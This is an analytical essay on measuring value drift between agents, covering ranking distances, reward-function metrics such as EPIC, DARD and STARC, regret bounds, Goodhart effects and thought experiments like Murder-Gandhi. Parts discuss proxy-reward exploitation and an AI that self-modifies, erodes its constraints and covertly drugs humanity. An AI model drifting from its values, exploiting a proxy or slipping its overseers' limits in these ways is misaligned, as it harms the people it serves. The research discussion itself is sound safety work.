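Can (2014), in *Weighted distances between preferences*, treats the importance of each position as adjustable. A disagreement about the top two options may matter more than one about the bottom two, or less, and two conditions define a class of distances that allow for either. Nishimura and Ok describe distances of this kind as the cheapest way to turn one ranking into the other by swapping neighbours, where each swap has a price that depends on its position:

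d(R, R′) = min Σ w(swap)

If the weights for swapping neighbours in the ranking a, b, c, d are 3 for the top pair, 2 for the middle pair and 1 for the bottom pair, the distance to c, b, a, d is 7. The change takes three swaps. Starting with the top pair gives a total weight of 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, and starting with the middle pair gives 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, which is the smaller total. If all the weights are equal, the result is the Kemeny distance or a multiple of it. Weights of 8, 4 and 2 give the top-difference.

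The top-difference at least derives its weights from counting menus. Someone who chooses weights of 3, 2 and 1 needs another reason for them, and it isn't obvious that differences at the top should always count more. Rast, in *Perspectival Disagreement*, describes politicians deciding how to respond to a country that is secretly building nuclear weapons. Their options are (a) unilateral sanctions, (b) diplomatic pressure through a coalition, (c) a threat of military intervention and (d) air strikes without warning. One politician ranks them a, b, c, d. A second swaps the first two options, and a third swaps the last two. Rast argues that the swap of c and d may well be the most important difference, even though it is at the bottom of the list, because those are the options likely to kill people. Many worries about value drift also concern what an agent would do only as a last resort.

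### Hyperpreferences

In Rast's example, the importance of a swap depends on what the options are, and politicians might disagree about it. One could therefore ask the agent itself which changes are large. A ranking of rankings is called a hyperpreference, and Amartya Sen and Richard Jeffrey both argued in the 1970s that we need something like it to describe how people compare preferences. A politician who ranks four options a, b, c, d might much rather come to rank them b, a, c, d than a, b, d, c.

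Asking for a complete hyperpreference is impractical. There are 24 ways to rank four options without ties, and over 3.6 million ways to rank ten. Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho (2025), in *Measuring Differences of Opinion*, therefore derive hyperpreferences from ordinary preferences using three axioms:

- Independence: a disagreement about one pair of options counts the same whatever the rankings say about other pairs, and whichever ranking the agent holds.
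- Disagreement aversion: if one ranking disagrees with the agent's own only in some of the places where another does, the agent prefers the first.
- Symmetry: if the agent is indifferent between a and b, or can't compare them, then a ranking that puts a first is no better or worse than one that puts b first.

Together these axioms are equivalent to a simple formula. Each pair of options has its own weights for the different kinds of disagreement (a reversal, a tie against a strict order, and so on). The agent adds up the weights of all the disagreements between its own ranking R₀ and another ranking R, and prefers rankings with a lower total:

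u(R₀, R) = Σ w(disagreement on each pair)

The politician could assign a weight of 1 to reversing a and b, and a weight of 5 to reversing c and d. The Kemeny distance is the special case where every reversal has a weight of 1 and every pair tied in one ranking but strictly ordered in the other has a weight of ½.

These distances are not neutral, because the weights depend on what the options are. They are still symmetric, since the total is the same from R₀ to R as from R to R₀. The top-difference is not one of them. It makes the swap of a and b larger than the swap of c and d when the starting ranking is a, b, c, d, but smaller when the starting ranking is d, c, b, a, and no fixed weights for the two pairs can do both. So two reasonable-looking sets of axioms lead to incompatible distances, and we have to decide whether the importance of a disagreement comes from the options themselves or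 from where the agent ranks them.

Disagreement aversion is also a strong assumption for someone who wants to measure drift. It implies that an agent always likes its own current ranking best, which rules out a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke, or anyone who hopes that education will change what they care about. The assumption is more natural in the case Nana Noumi and colleagues have in mind, where a citizen judges a government's priorities by her own. Without it, a hyperpreference can put some other ranking first, but then it shows whether the agent would welcome a change rather than how large the change is.

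Rast gives up symmetry instead. He starts from Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each option has moved, and multiplies each option's movement by a weight that depends on its place in the judging agent's ranking. With four options, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the ranking a, b, c, d becomes c, a, b, d. Option c has moved two places, and a and b have moved one place each.

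- The starting agent ranks c third and gets 1 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 11.
- The later agent ranks c first and gets 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 13.

A threshold of 12 would catch this change if the distance were measured with the later agent's weights, but would miss it with the starting agent's. The starting agent's weights seem better for protecting the starting values, but they make it easy to miss an option that used to be unimportant and now dominates. Rast also describes versions in which an outside observer's ranking sets the weights, so two observers who know both rankings perfectly can disagree about how far apart the rankings are.

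### New options and cut-offs

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of options. If we add a fifth option, e, and both rankings put it last, the top-difference for swapping a and b doubles from 8 to 16, because adding e to each affected menu creates another affected menu. If both rankings put e first, the top-difference stays at 8, because e is the top choice in every menu that contains it. The Kemeny distance stays at 1 in both cases, as reducibility requires.

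Comparing the rankings is harder when only the later agent has heard of e. We could leave e out, but then we would miss any alarming views the agent developed about new options. We could also treat the starting agent as unable to compare e with anything. If the later agent still ranks the old options a, b, c, d in that order and has only added e, it has gained four comparisons, which gives a Kemeny distance of 2. This is twice the distance for swapping its two favourite options. The top-difference is 15 wherever e goes in the ranking, compared with 16 for swapping a and b while e remains incomparable. An agent that learns about new options would soon cross any threshold low enough to catch a swap at the top.

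A threshold also needs a scale. Nana Noumi and colleagues prove that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the hyperpreference unchanged, so the total has no natural unit. Nishimura and Ok acknowledge that the size of a top-difference means little without a benchmark, and calculate the largest possible value to serve as one. For rankings without ties, it is 22 with four options and 2,026 with ten. Swapping the top two options is 36% of the maximum with four options and 25% with ten, so the swap would exceed a 30% threshold only on the shorter list. By the Kemeny distance, the same swap is 17% of the maximum with four options and 2% with ten. The maximum is the distance to an agent with the opposite preferences, and the axioms don't determine what fraction of that distance is too far.

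## Distances between reward functions and the losses they bound

Reward functions include the strengths of preference that rankings leave out. This suggests a better basis for a threshold: how much the earlier agent would lose, by its own values, if the later agent got its way. This loss is called regret, and some distances between reward functions have been proven to put an upper limit on it.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

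Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, and a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is 0.9. Its designer adds a bonus of 9 for entering the kitchen from the hall, a penalty of 10 for going back, and a penalty of 1 for every step it stays in the kitchen. The robot's best behaviour stays the same despite these large changes to the reward, because the penalties after each entry cancel the bonus. If the robot enters and leaves on the next step, the penalty of 10 comes one step later, so it counts as 9. If it stays forever, the penalties come to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9.

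This kind of change is called potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. In the example, Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. Over a long run, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best, and that any other added term changes them for some reward function in some environment. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged.

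Comparing only what the agents do would avoid this problem, but agents with different values can behave identically for a long time. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers A to B to C and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C to B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unavailable, then goes to C, the user's least favourite.

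### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores shaping and rescaling and needs no trained agent. The first step is to canonicalise each reward function, which means converting it to a standard form that is the same however someone has shaped it:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

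The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, with S and S′ drawn independently. The formula subtracts the average reward for moving on from s, adds γ times the average reward for moving on from s′, and subtracts a constant.

To see this work, take the robot's bonuses and penalties on their own and give the two rooms equal weight. Entering the kitchen from the hall earns 9. The average reward for a move that starts in the hall is 4.5 (0 for staying and 9 for entering the kitchen), for one that starts in the kitchen it is −5.5, and over all moves it is −0.5. The canonical reward for entering the kitchen is therefore

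9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0

The other three moves also come to 0, so the shaping has disappeared.

The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical reward functions, over a chosen distribution of situations, and turn it into a Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

EPIC is a pseudometric that gives a distance of 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, which solves the problem with the left and right buttons. Rewards of 1 and 0 for the two buttons are at distance 0 from rewards of 10 and 0, and at distance 1 from rewards of −10 and 0.

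EPIC also has a regret bound. If agent A's rewards are R_A, and agent B acts in the way that is best by its own rewards R_B, then A's regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of A's rewards. The constant K depends on how well the chosen distribution covers what the agents would do. If one of them would make some move 50 times as often as the move appears in the distribution, K has to be at least 50.

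Gleave and colleagues compared four learned reward functions with the true one in a simulated maze. Measured on situations from random movement, two were less than 0.07 from the true function. Agents trained on those two scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true rewards. The other two were more than 0.57 away, and agents trained on them scored −27 and −31. The pattern held when the researchers moved the maze's wall.

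### Leaving out impossible situations

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include moves that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward function is unreliable for such moves. For example, the training data for a home robot's reward function contains no cases of the robot teleporting across a room, so the function could assign that move any value.

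Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps both of EPIC's steps but draws next states from a model of how the environment works. The bracket in the first step becomes

γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The last term can still include an impossible move, because S″ need not be reachable from S′.

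Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a reward function that matched the true one, up to shaping, on every possible move and returned random noise on impossible ones. In an environment with bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward function was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. EPIC also ranked two learned reward functions in the wrong order for a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on the first scored 33 and agents trained on the second scored 82, but the first had the smaller EPIC distance, 0.165 compared with 0.182. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the first and 0.050 for the second.

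DARD relies on the environment staying much the same, which may be fine for a robot arm but is a serious limitation for measuring value drift. If an agent has come to favour something it currently has no way of doing, DARD will hardly reflect the change, even though it will matter as soon as the agent gets the opportunity. DARD also works badly where neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the reward function then dominate the comparison.

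### Bounds in both directions

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds a third harmless change, which is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, an action that gives a reward of 1 whether a coin lands heads or tails has the same average reward as one that gives 2 on heads and 0 on tails. Together with shaping and rescaling, this covers every change that preserves how a reward function orders all policies in a given environment. EPIC and DARD were designed to remove only shaping and rescaling.

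STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. Each one canonicalises the rewards, divides them by some measure of their size and then measures the distance between the results. One way to canonicalise is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = average of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a possible result of the action, and V is the total reward the agent can expect from a state if it follows some fixed policy, such as acting at random. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both reward functions put all policies in the same order.

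Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a distance d should have. Suppose policy π₂ scores at least as high as policy π₁ under the second reward function, R₂. Switching from π₁ to π₂ may still reduce the total reward under the first reward function, R₁. They compare this loss with the range, the difference between the best and worst totals that any policy can get under R₁.

- A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that the loss is never more than U × range × d.
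- A distance is complete if there is a constant L above zero such that, for any two reward functions, some such switch causes a loss of at least L × range × d. (A further condition covers reward functions that are indifferent between all policies.)

A distance between reward functions is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss, and complete if a large distance always means that a large loss is possible. All STARC metrics have both properties, and any two distances that have both are equal up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues call this "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between reward functions. That description seems too strong for anyone who needs a threshold, because if one distance can be anywhere from half to double another, the larger of two changes under one can be the smaller under the other.

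EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Its regret bound depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be much larger than the range. If the moves an agent can make are worth between 0 and 0.01, and impossible moves are worth 100, then losing 0.01 is the largest possible loss on a single choice, but it is tiny compared with the overall size of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC can give a positive distance between reward functions that order all policies identically. DARD does the same in a world of three states that follow each other in a fixed loop whatever the agent does, and Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound for it. EPIC was designed not to depend on the environment, however, while a STARC metric has to be recomputed for each one.

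Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments to see which distances best predict regret. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. The corresponding STARC metric reached 0.856, or 0.873 when it summed absolute differences instead of squared ones.

Estimating a STARC metric in a larger environment was harder. In a simulated robot arm, the estimates correctly ranked three reward functions by their distance from the true one: 1.71 for its opposite, 1.38 for a random one, and 1.26 for one with a second, lesser target. But a shaped version of the true reward function had an estimated distance of 0.90 when its real distance is 0, probably because the method turns all sampling noise into extra distance. With these estimates, any threshold below 0.9 would flag an agent whose preferences hadn't changed.

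### A small distance and a total loss

Suppose two agents evaluate 1,000 equally weighted outcomes. They both value 500 of them at 1 and 499 at 0. The last outcome is worth 0 to the first agent and 2 to the second.

For a single choice, canonicalising only subtracts the average, which makes no difference to the correlation. The variances are 0.25 and 0.252 and the covariance is 0.249, so

ρ = 0.249 / √(0.25 × 0.252) ≈ 0.992

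D = √((1 − 0.992)/2) ≈ 0.063

This is a small distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting reversed pairs also gives a small distance, since the Kemeny distance is 749.5 and there are 499,500 pairs. But if the second agent can choose any outcome, it will choose the last one, which is among the worst for the first agent, so the first agent loses everything it could have had. With a million outcomes in the same proportions, the distance would be only 0.002, and the loss would be the same.

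This doesn't contradict EPIC's regret bound. The second agent picks the last outcome every time, but the outcome has a weight of only 1/1,000 in the distribution, so K has to be 1,000. With ‖R_A‖₂ as the root mean square of the first agent's rewards, about 0.71, and γ = 0 because there is only one choice, the regret is at most

16 × 1,000 × 0.71 × 0.063 ≈ 710

The first agent can't lose more than 1, so the bound is true but useless. To rule out a total loss this way, we would need a distance below about 0.00009.

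A sound metric has the same problem. One STARC metric is twice the Pearson distance here, or 0.126, and the loss is the whole range, so U must be at least 8. If the last outcome were worth only slightly more than 1 to the second agent, that agent would still choose it, but the STARC distance would be about 0.063 and U would have to be at least 16. For a million outcomes, U must be at least 500.

Gleave and colleagues built a similar trap for their own method, a reward function called "Mirage". It matched the true one except near a single state on the far side of the maze's wall, and it made that state worth more than the real goal. Random movement rarely reached the state, so the distance was 0.017, smaller than for any of the four learned reward functions, but the agent trained on Mirage scored −30. When the situations came from a mixture of random and expert movement, which did reach the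 state, the distance rose to 0.40. This approach works only if someone thinks to sample the right places, which is harder when the flaw wasn't introduced deliberately.

### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values have this problem. A powerful optimiser that lacked a single component of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives a mathematical version of this argument. As Skalse and colleagues summarise it, an agent whose rewards depend on only some of the features that matter can do arbitrarily badly under certain assumptions. This is easy to imagine when resources are limited, because the agent has a reason to take them from anything its rewards don't depend on.

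In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks whether the same argument applies between people. Humans share genes, brains and much of their culture, but nobody has shown that this is enough to keep their values close once each person has reflected at length and gained the power to optimise hard. If it isn't, most people's values might be about as bad for each other as those of an AI that wants only paperclips. One could say the same of Fred at twenty and at forty, in which case no threshold above zero would be safe.

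One reply is that the loss depends on what the agents disagree about. Suppose instead that the second agent values the last outcome at 0 but one of the 500 good outcomes at 3. The distance is again 0.063, but the second agent now chooses an outcome that the first agent likes as much as any other, so nothing is lost. If most human disagreement is about which of many good futures is best, people's values may not be very fragile relative to each other. This is an assumption about human values, though, and we can't test it by computing a distance.

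The loss also depends on how hard the agent optimises. If the second agent in the original example picked at random from its 501 favourite outcomes, it would choose the bad one only one time in 501, and the first agent would get 0.998 on average. This is a good reply for weak optimisers, but it doesn't answer the fragility claim, which was always about strong optimisers.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on proxy rewards that differed by varying amounts from the true ones. They looked for cases where more optimisation first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, predicts this pattern. They found a drop in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and it was less common when the proxy was closer to the true reward, so small errors don't always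 lead to a drop. But the rewards were random and the environments had a few hundred states at most, so we can't use the 19.3% to estimate how often it would happen with human values.

### From a tolerable loss to a threshold

A sound distance lets us derive a threshold from the loss we are willing to accept. If we can tolerate losing a share t of the range, any distance up to t/U is safe. If the distance is also complete, then at any distance above t/L there is some switch that the later agent wouldn't object to and that would lose more than t. Between t/U and t/L, we can't tell from the distance alone whether such a switch exists.

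For 1,000 outcomes and a tolerable loss of 10%, the first cut-off is at most 0.1/16, or about 0.006. This cut-off depends on how much people are prepared to lose, which they can at least debate. It is very strict because it protects against the worst change of that size. The harmless change above, at 0.125, is twenty times the cut-off.

Karwowski and colleagues start from a limit on the distance and work out how far the agent can safely optimise. Their distance, a STARC metric, is the angle between two reward functions after removing the differences that don't affect the order of policies. The two agents in the example are 7.2° apart.

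To see how the rule works, we can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. An agent that is optimising the proxy moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, and then slides along the face in whatever direction still gains the most. Each turn makes the gains slower and can take the agent away from what the true rewards favour. If the true rewards are within an angle θ of the proxy, the agent should stop at the first step where

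gain in proxy reward / change in behaviour < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

Karwowski and colleagues prove that this inequality holds exactly when the next step would be a loss under some reward function within θ of the proxy. With θ = 30°, for example, the agent stops once its rate of gain falls below half the maximum possible.

We can try this on the 1,000 outcomes, with the second agent's values as the proxy and the first agent's as the true rewards. The agent optimizing the proxy starts by choosing at random. It first moves away from the 499 outcomes that both agents value at 0, until it never chooses them. It then has a 0.4% chance of choosing the last outcome, and the average true reward is 0.996. It can gain more only by giving up the 500 good outcomes for the last one, and the rate of gain falls to 6.3% of the steepest rate. This is below the limit of 12.6%, the sine of 7.2°, so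 the agent stops. If we had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 3°, the limit would have been 5.2%, and the agent would have gone all the way to the last outcome.

Used this way, the rule allows quite a lot of drift if the later agent doesn't optimize too hard. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, it prevented every drop in true reward. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a drop in every reward function within the angle, and further optimization would have increased most of them. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, which is what we were trying to find for an agent whose values are changing.

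### Measures that depend on how the agent chooses

EPIC and STARC compare the agents' rewards, but we could also compare the choices those rewards lead to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer trying out different kinds of film. The paper scores the observer's guesses in three ways, each of which could also compare an agent's starting values with its later ones.

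The best-response distance is the true reward an agent loses by doing what is best under the other reward function. Norm-based measures first adjust the two sets of rewards to have the same total, then add up the gaps between them or take the largest gap.

The third measure uses KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x)/q(x))

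The KL divergence from p to q, KL(p‖q), is zero only when p and q are the same, and large when p often produces things that are very unlikely under q. It isn't a metric, because the order matters. If p is a fair coin and q lands heads 90% of the time, KL(p‖q) is 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is 0.37. AI developers use it as a penalty in training to keep a model's behaviour close to its starting point.

To apply KL divergence to rewards, Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn each reward function into a policy that usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The table compares the second agent with the first for the two changes above, with the second agent's policy as p.

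| Measure | Last outcome worth 2 (total loss) | One good outcome worth 3 (no loss) |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Largest gap in rewards | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| KL divergence, β = 1 | 0.0045 | 0.012 |
| KL divergence, β = 10 | 15.7 | 6.2 |
| Best-response distance | 1 | 0 |

EPIC and the largest gap don't distinguish the disastrous change from the harmless one. KL divergence ranks the harmless change as larger when the agents choose carelessly, and the disastrous change as larger when they choose well. At β = 10, the second agent picks the last outcome 98% of the time in the disastrous case. Setting a threshold on KL divergence therefore requires an assumption about how competent the agent is, and an agent that gets better at getting what it wants can cross the threshold without any further change in its values.

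Best-response distance covers only the agent's favourite option. An agent that prefers A to C to B is at distance zero from a user who prefers A to B to C, until A becomes unavailable and the agent picks C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly point out that we may want to recover rewards that would still lead to good behaviour in a different environment.

Unfortunately, best-response error may also be the only one of these measures we can reliably estimate for a skilled agent. They prove that if all we know about the learner is that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero, an observer can keep the best-response error low by copying the learner's last action. No method can guarantee the same for KL divergence or the norms. Their counterexample is a learner that always takes the same action, which fits both a reward function where all actions are equally good and one where only that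 action is worth anything. Similarly, if Fred always chooses to be a pilot, we learn nothing about how he ranks the other four jobs, and his opinion of them could change completely without showing up in his choices. They do prove a guarantee for the largest gap when the learner makes mistakes according to the β rule and its estimates of the rewards improve over time, because the frequency of each mistake then shows how bad the learner thinks it is.

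## Thought experiments on thresholds and gradual change

A threshold derived from a tolerable loss applies to the difference between an earlier agent and a later one, regardless of how many steps lie between them. Several philosophers and AI safety writers have imagined agents that change gradually, approve of each change, and end up with preferences their earlier selves would have hated. We can't use invented cases to estimate how often this happens, but we can use them to find which thresholds would fail if it did.

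### Seven Armstrongs

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, objects to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on people's extrapolated wishes. He doesn't trust even his own extrapolated wishes, because he can imagine them developing like this:

| Version | What he cares about | What he changes next, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1 | What he cares about today | Values other humans more, because he wants to be more altruistic |
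| Armstrong 2 | Other humans, more than before | Becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals, because he wants to be more altruistic still |
| Armstrong 3 | All humans equally, and animals to some extent | Extends equal concern to all sentient creatures, because he wonders why humans should count for more |
| Armstrong 4 | All sentient creatures | Extends his concern to all living things, because sentience has no clear definition |
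| Armstrong 5 | All living things | Extends it to everything worthwhile, including art, because viruses blur the line between living and non-living |
| Armstrong 6 | Everything worthwhile | Extends it to everything, because anything may be beautiful to the right beholder |
| Armstrong 7 | Everything | Tries to destroy all life, because animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, and plans a world of stasis for the objects that remain |

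Armstrong claims only that such a path is possible, and says other paths could end in complete indifference. He argues that even if the person you hope to become would act well, that person might choose badly about whom to become next, and that the risk is greater after several rounds. He therefore wants his initial values to dominate "when there is a large conflict". This rule is a threshold with a fixed reference point, though he doesn't say how large the conflict has to be.

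One could defend Armstrong 7's values as the ones Armstrong would reach by a path he wants to follow. Armstrong answers that, now he knows where the path leads, he has to change it, although he isn't sure whether to give up altruism, altering his own motivation or learning more. He doesn't count it in Armstrong 7's favour that the changes started from his own values, since torture could probably make him accept any values. That comparison shows that a causal link to the starting values isn't enough to give the later ones authority. The two cases still differ, because each Armstrong chose the next change and a torture victim doesn't.

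Some preference distances would miss most of the change along this path. Suppose we compare the seven versions only on whether they would rather preserve life or destroy it. Nothing in the story suggests that the first six disagree, so the distance stays at zero for five steps and jumps to its maximum at the sixth. A distance based on how much each version cares about animals, plants and rocks would show movement much earlier.

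### Which step to forbid

In the comments under Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky imagines showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what extrapolation should not do. The AI accepts the example, then asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state a general rule prohibiting it. In a continuation by the commenter cousin_it, the human admits he isn't smart enough to answer and asks for a small upgrade, and the AI asks him for a general rule for identifying safe upgrades.

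Others did try to name the step. Manfred chose the first, arguing that getting the first few steps right without knowing what you were doing would be quite a coincidence, and that "more altruism" is too vague a goal to preserve anyone's values. Lukstafi chose the last, arguing that it is plainly wrong while the earlier ones have reasons behind them. Leplen rejected equal altruism towards all sentient creatures as impossible. Moridinamael pointed to Armstrong 5 and said that his plan to value all worthwhile things is circular, which he should have noticed if extrapolation was making him smarter.

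These answers all fault the reasoning at some step rather than the size of the step. Armstrong told one critic to substitute another example of drift if this one didn't convince him. That is fair, but it means a rule against these particular mistakes may not help with the next case. Forbidding the first step would also stop anyone who merely wants to be kinder.

Another commenter considered letting the present self veto any change whose eventual consequences it dislikes, including any later changes it leads to. This would be safe, but a profoundly racist person would never accept a less biased version of his values. As a compromise, the commenter suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person and the extrapolated self who speaks for them. In the example, two steps lead to Armstrong 3 and three lead to Armstrong 4, who cares about people and animals equally but has no plans involving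 the rocks.

Limiting the number of steps limits how far preferences can move only if the size of each step is also limited. Nobody has said what counts as one step, so someone could describe the whole path from Armstrong 1 to Armstrong 7 as two steps. The commenter would also let the extrapolated self raise the limit later, so the process could continue forever if every third self grants three more steps.

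Two commenters object to the veto for a different reason. Lukas Gloor imagines a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. The man's prediction is correct, but he is wrong to treat it as a reason to refuse. Gloor concludes that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments. Vratko Polak imagines children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and who set out to solve "the problem of growing up".

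The children's case is unclear. CAE Jones replied that many adults worry about jobs and bank accounts only to keep the quality of life they had as children. If so, much of the change is in means, not values. Armstrong didn't concede that the children would be wrong, and said that his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, were considering whether it would be moral to create beings with adult intelligence and children's preferences. The eighteenth-century man is a harder case for anyone who wants starting values to be the final standard, because nearly everyone today thinks his were bad.

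### Few end points from many starts

Armstrong also suggested looking at the values where extrapolation stops, which he calls its attractors. If there are only a few, the process determines the outcome more than the starting values do. When cousin_it replied that this might mean objective morality exists, Armstrong asked him to suppose there were ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors. On average, ten billion different moralities would then lead to each attractor. Armstrong thought this would rule out a single true morality and show that the process was flawed.

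A commenter called gjm didn't see why having few end points would be a flaw, since most optimisation processes have few acceptable ones, however many starting points they have. People who make different guesses at a long multiplication all reach the same answer once they work it out, and nobody considers that a flaw in arithmetic. But Yudkowsky's procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant also has few end points. So we can't tell from the number of end points whether a process is finding good answers or discarding the preferences it started with. We would have to look at why different starting points lead to the same end point.

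A threshold on how far values may move limits which people can converge. Suppose two people's values are 60 points apart on some metric, and extrapolation takes both to the same end point. By the triangle inequality, their distances to that end point must add up to at least 60, so at least one person has moved 30 points or more. If nobody may move more than 5 points from where they started, two people can reach the same values only if they began within 10 points of each other. For reflection to bring humanity together, many people's values would have to change a lot.

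It isn't clear that extrapolation would converge. In a related post, *CEV*, Armstrong points out that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat the people around them in much the same way, but would vote differently and, given complete power, would design very different universes. He concludes that coherence gets harder the further we extrapolate. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* is more optimistic about extrapolating powerful people, but it still denies that all minds converge as they become wiser and allows that humans might diverge radically too.

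### Murder-Gandhi

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) imagines that somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows that people would die if he took it. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. A Gandhi with 99% of his pacifism is still very unlikely to kill anybody, and the money could save lives, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

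The original Gandhi might plan to stop after five pills, perhaps because 95% is the lowest level of pacifism at which he can be certain of still acting on his ideals. But 95%-Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 points less pacifist, 95%-Gandhi will plan to stop at 90%, 90%-Gandhi will plan to stop at 85%, and so on until Gandhi is killing people indiscriminately.

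Each Gandhi applies the same limit of 5 points, but he measures it from himself. Let G₀ be the original Gandhi and Gₙ the Gandhi after n rounds of five pills. The triangle inequality gives

d(G₀; Gₙ) ≤ d(G₀; G₁) + d(G₁; G₂) + … + d(Gₙ₋₁; Gₙ) ≤ 5n

With a moving reference, the limit applies to each term of the sum, so the total can reach 5n points after n rounds. After 20 rounds it can reach 100 points, which leaves Gandhi with $100 million and no reluctance to murder. With a fixed reference, the limit applies to d(G₀; Gₙ) itself, so he stops after five pills with $5 million, however many more offers he gets.

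Gandhi reaches the maximum of 5n only because every pill pushes his values in the same direction. If they had changed at random, some steps would have cancelled others, and his values would have moved much less overall under a moving limit. A moving limit is most dangerous when something keeps pushing in one direction, as the money does here, and when each change makes the next more acceptable.

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* applies the example to an AI that edits its own parameters. In the essay, each version may reduce its adherence to some constraint by up to 5% of its present level. If each version makes the full reduction, adherence falls to 90.25% of the original after two rounds, below half after 14, and below a tenth after 45, but it never reaches zero. The essay also describes how a change may cause no visible harm for many rounds. In one of its examples, an AI gradually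 comes to think of human well-being in terms of brain chemistry, and nobody notices until it is powerful enough to drug the entire human race.

Without some way of enforcing the limit, Gandhi might be wise to refuse even the first pill, because if taking it predictably leads to taking the hundredth, he is choosing between no pills and all of them. Alexander finds this odd, since 99%-Gandhi may be almost indistinguishable from the original, and Gandhi would give up almost nothing for the million dollars.

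### Who enforces the limit

Alexander's solution is a Schelling fence, an arbitrary point that becomes special because people treat it as a dividing line and commit to defending it. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could hand the things he values most to a friend, who would destroy them all if Gandhi took a sixth.

The friend is a better choice than the oath because he hasn't taken any pills. An oath works only as long as the later Gandhi cares about oaths, or about what the original Gandhi wanted, and the pills might weaken that too. 95%-Gandhi would happily make a new commitment at 90%. Perrier (2026) describes the general problem in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*. When a system can modify every part of itself, including whatever judges the modifications, the criterion for judging a replacement may also become replaceable.

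Moridinamael's version of this for Armstrong keeps Armstrong 1 and has him approve each successor, which makes the starting agent the enforcer. This is easier for software than for people, since a developer can store an old model and run it again. But a stored Armstrong 1 has to understand what he is approving, and he may find Armstrong 6 as hard to understand as today's Fred finds his remote future selves.

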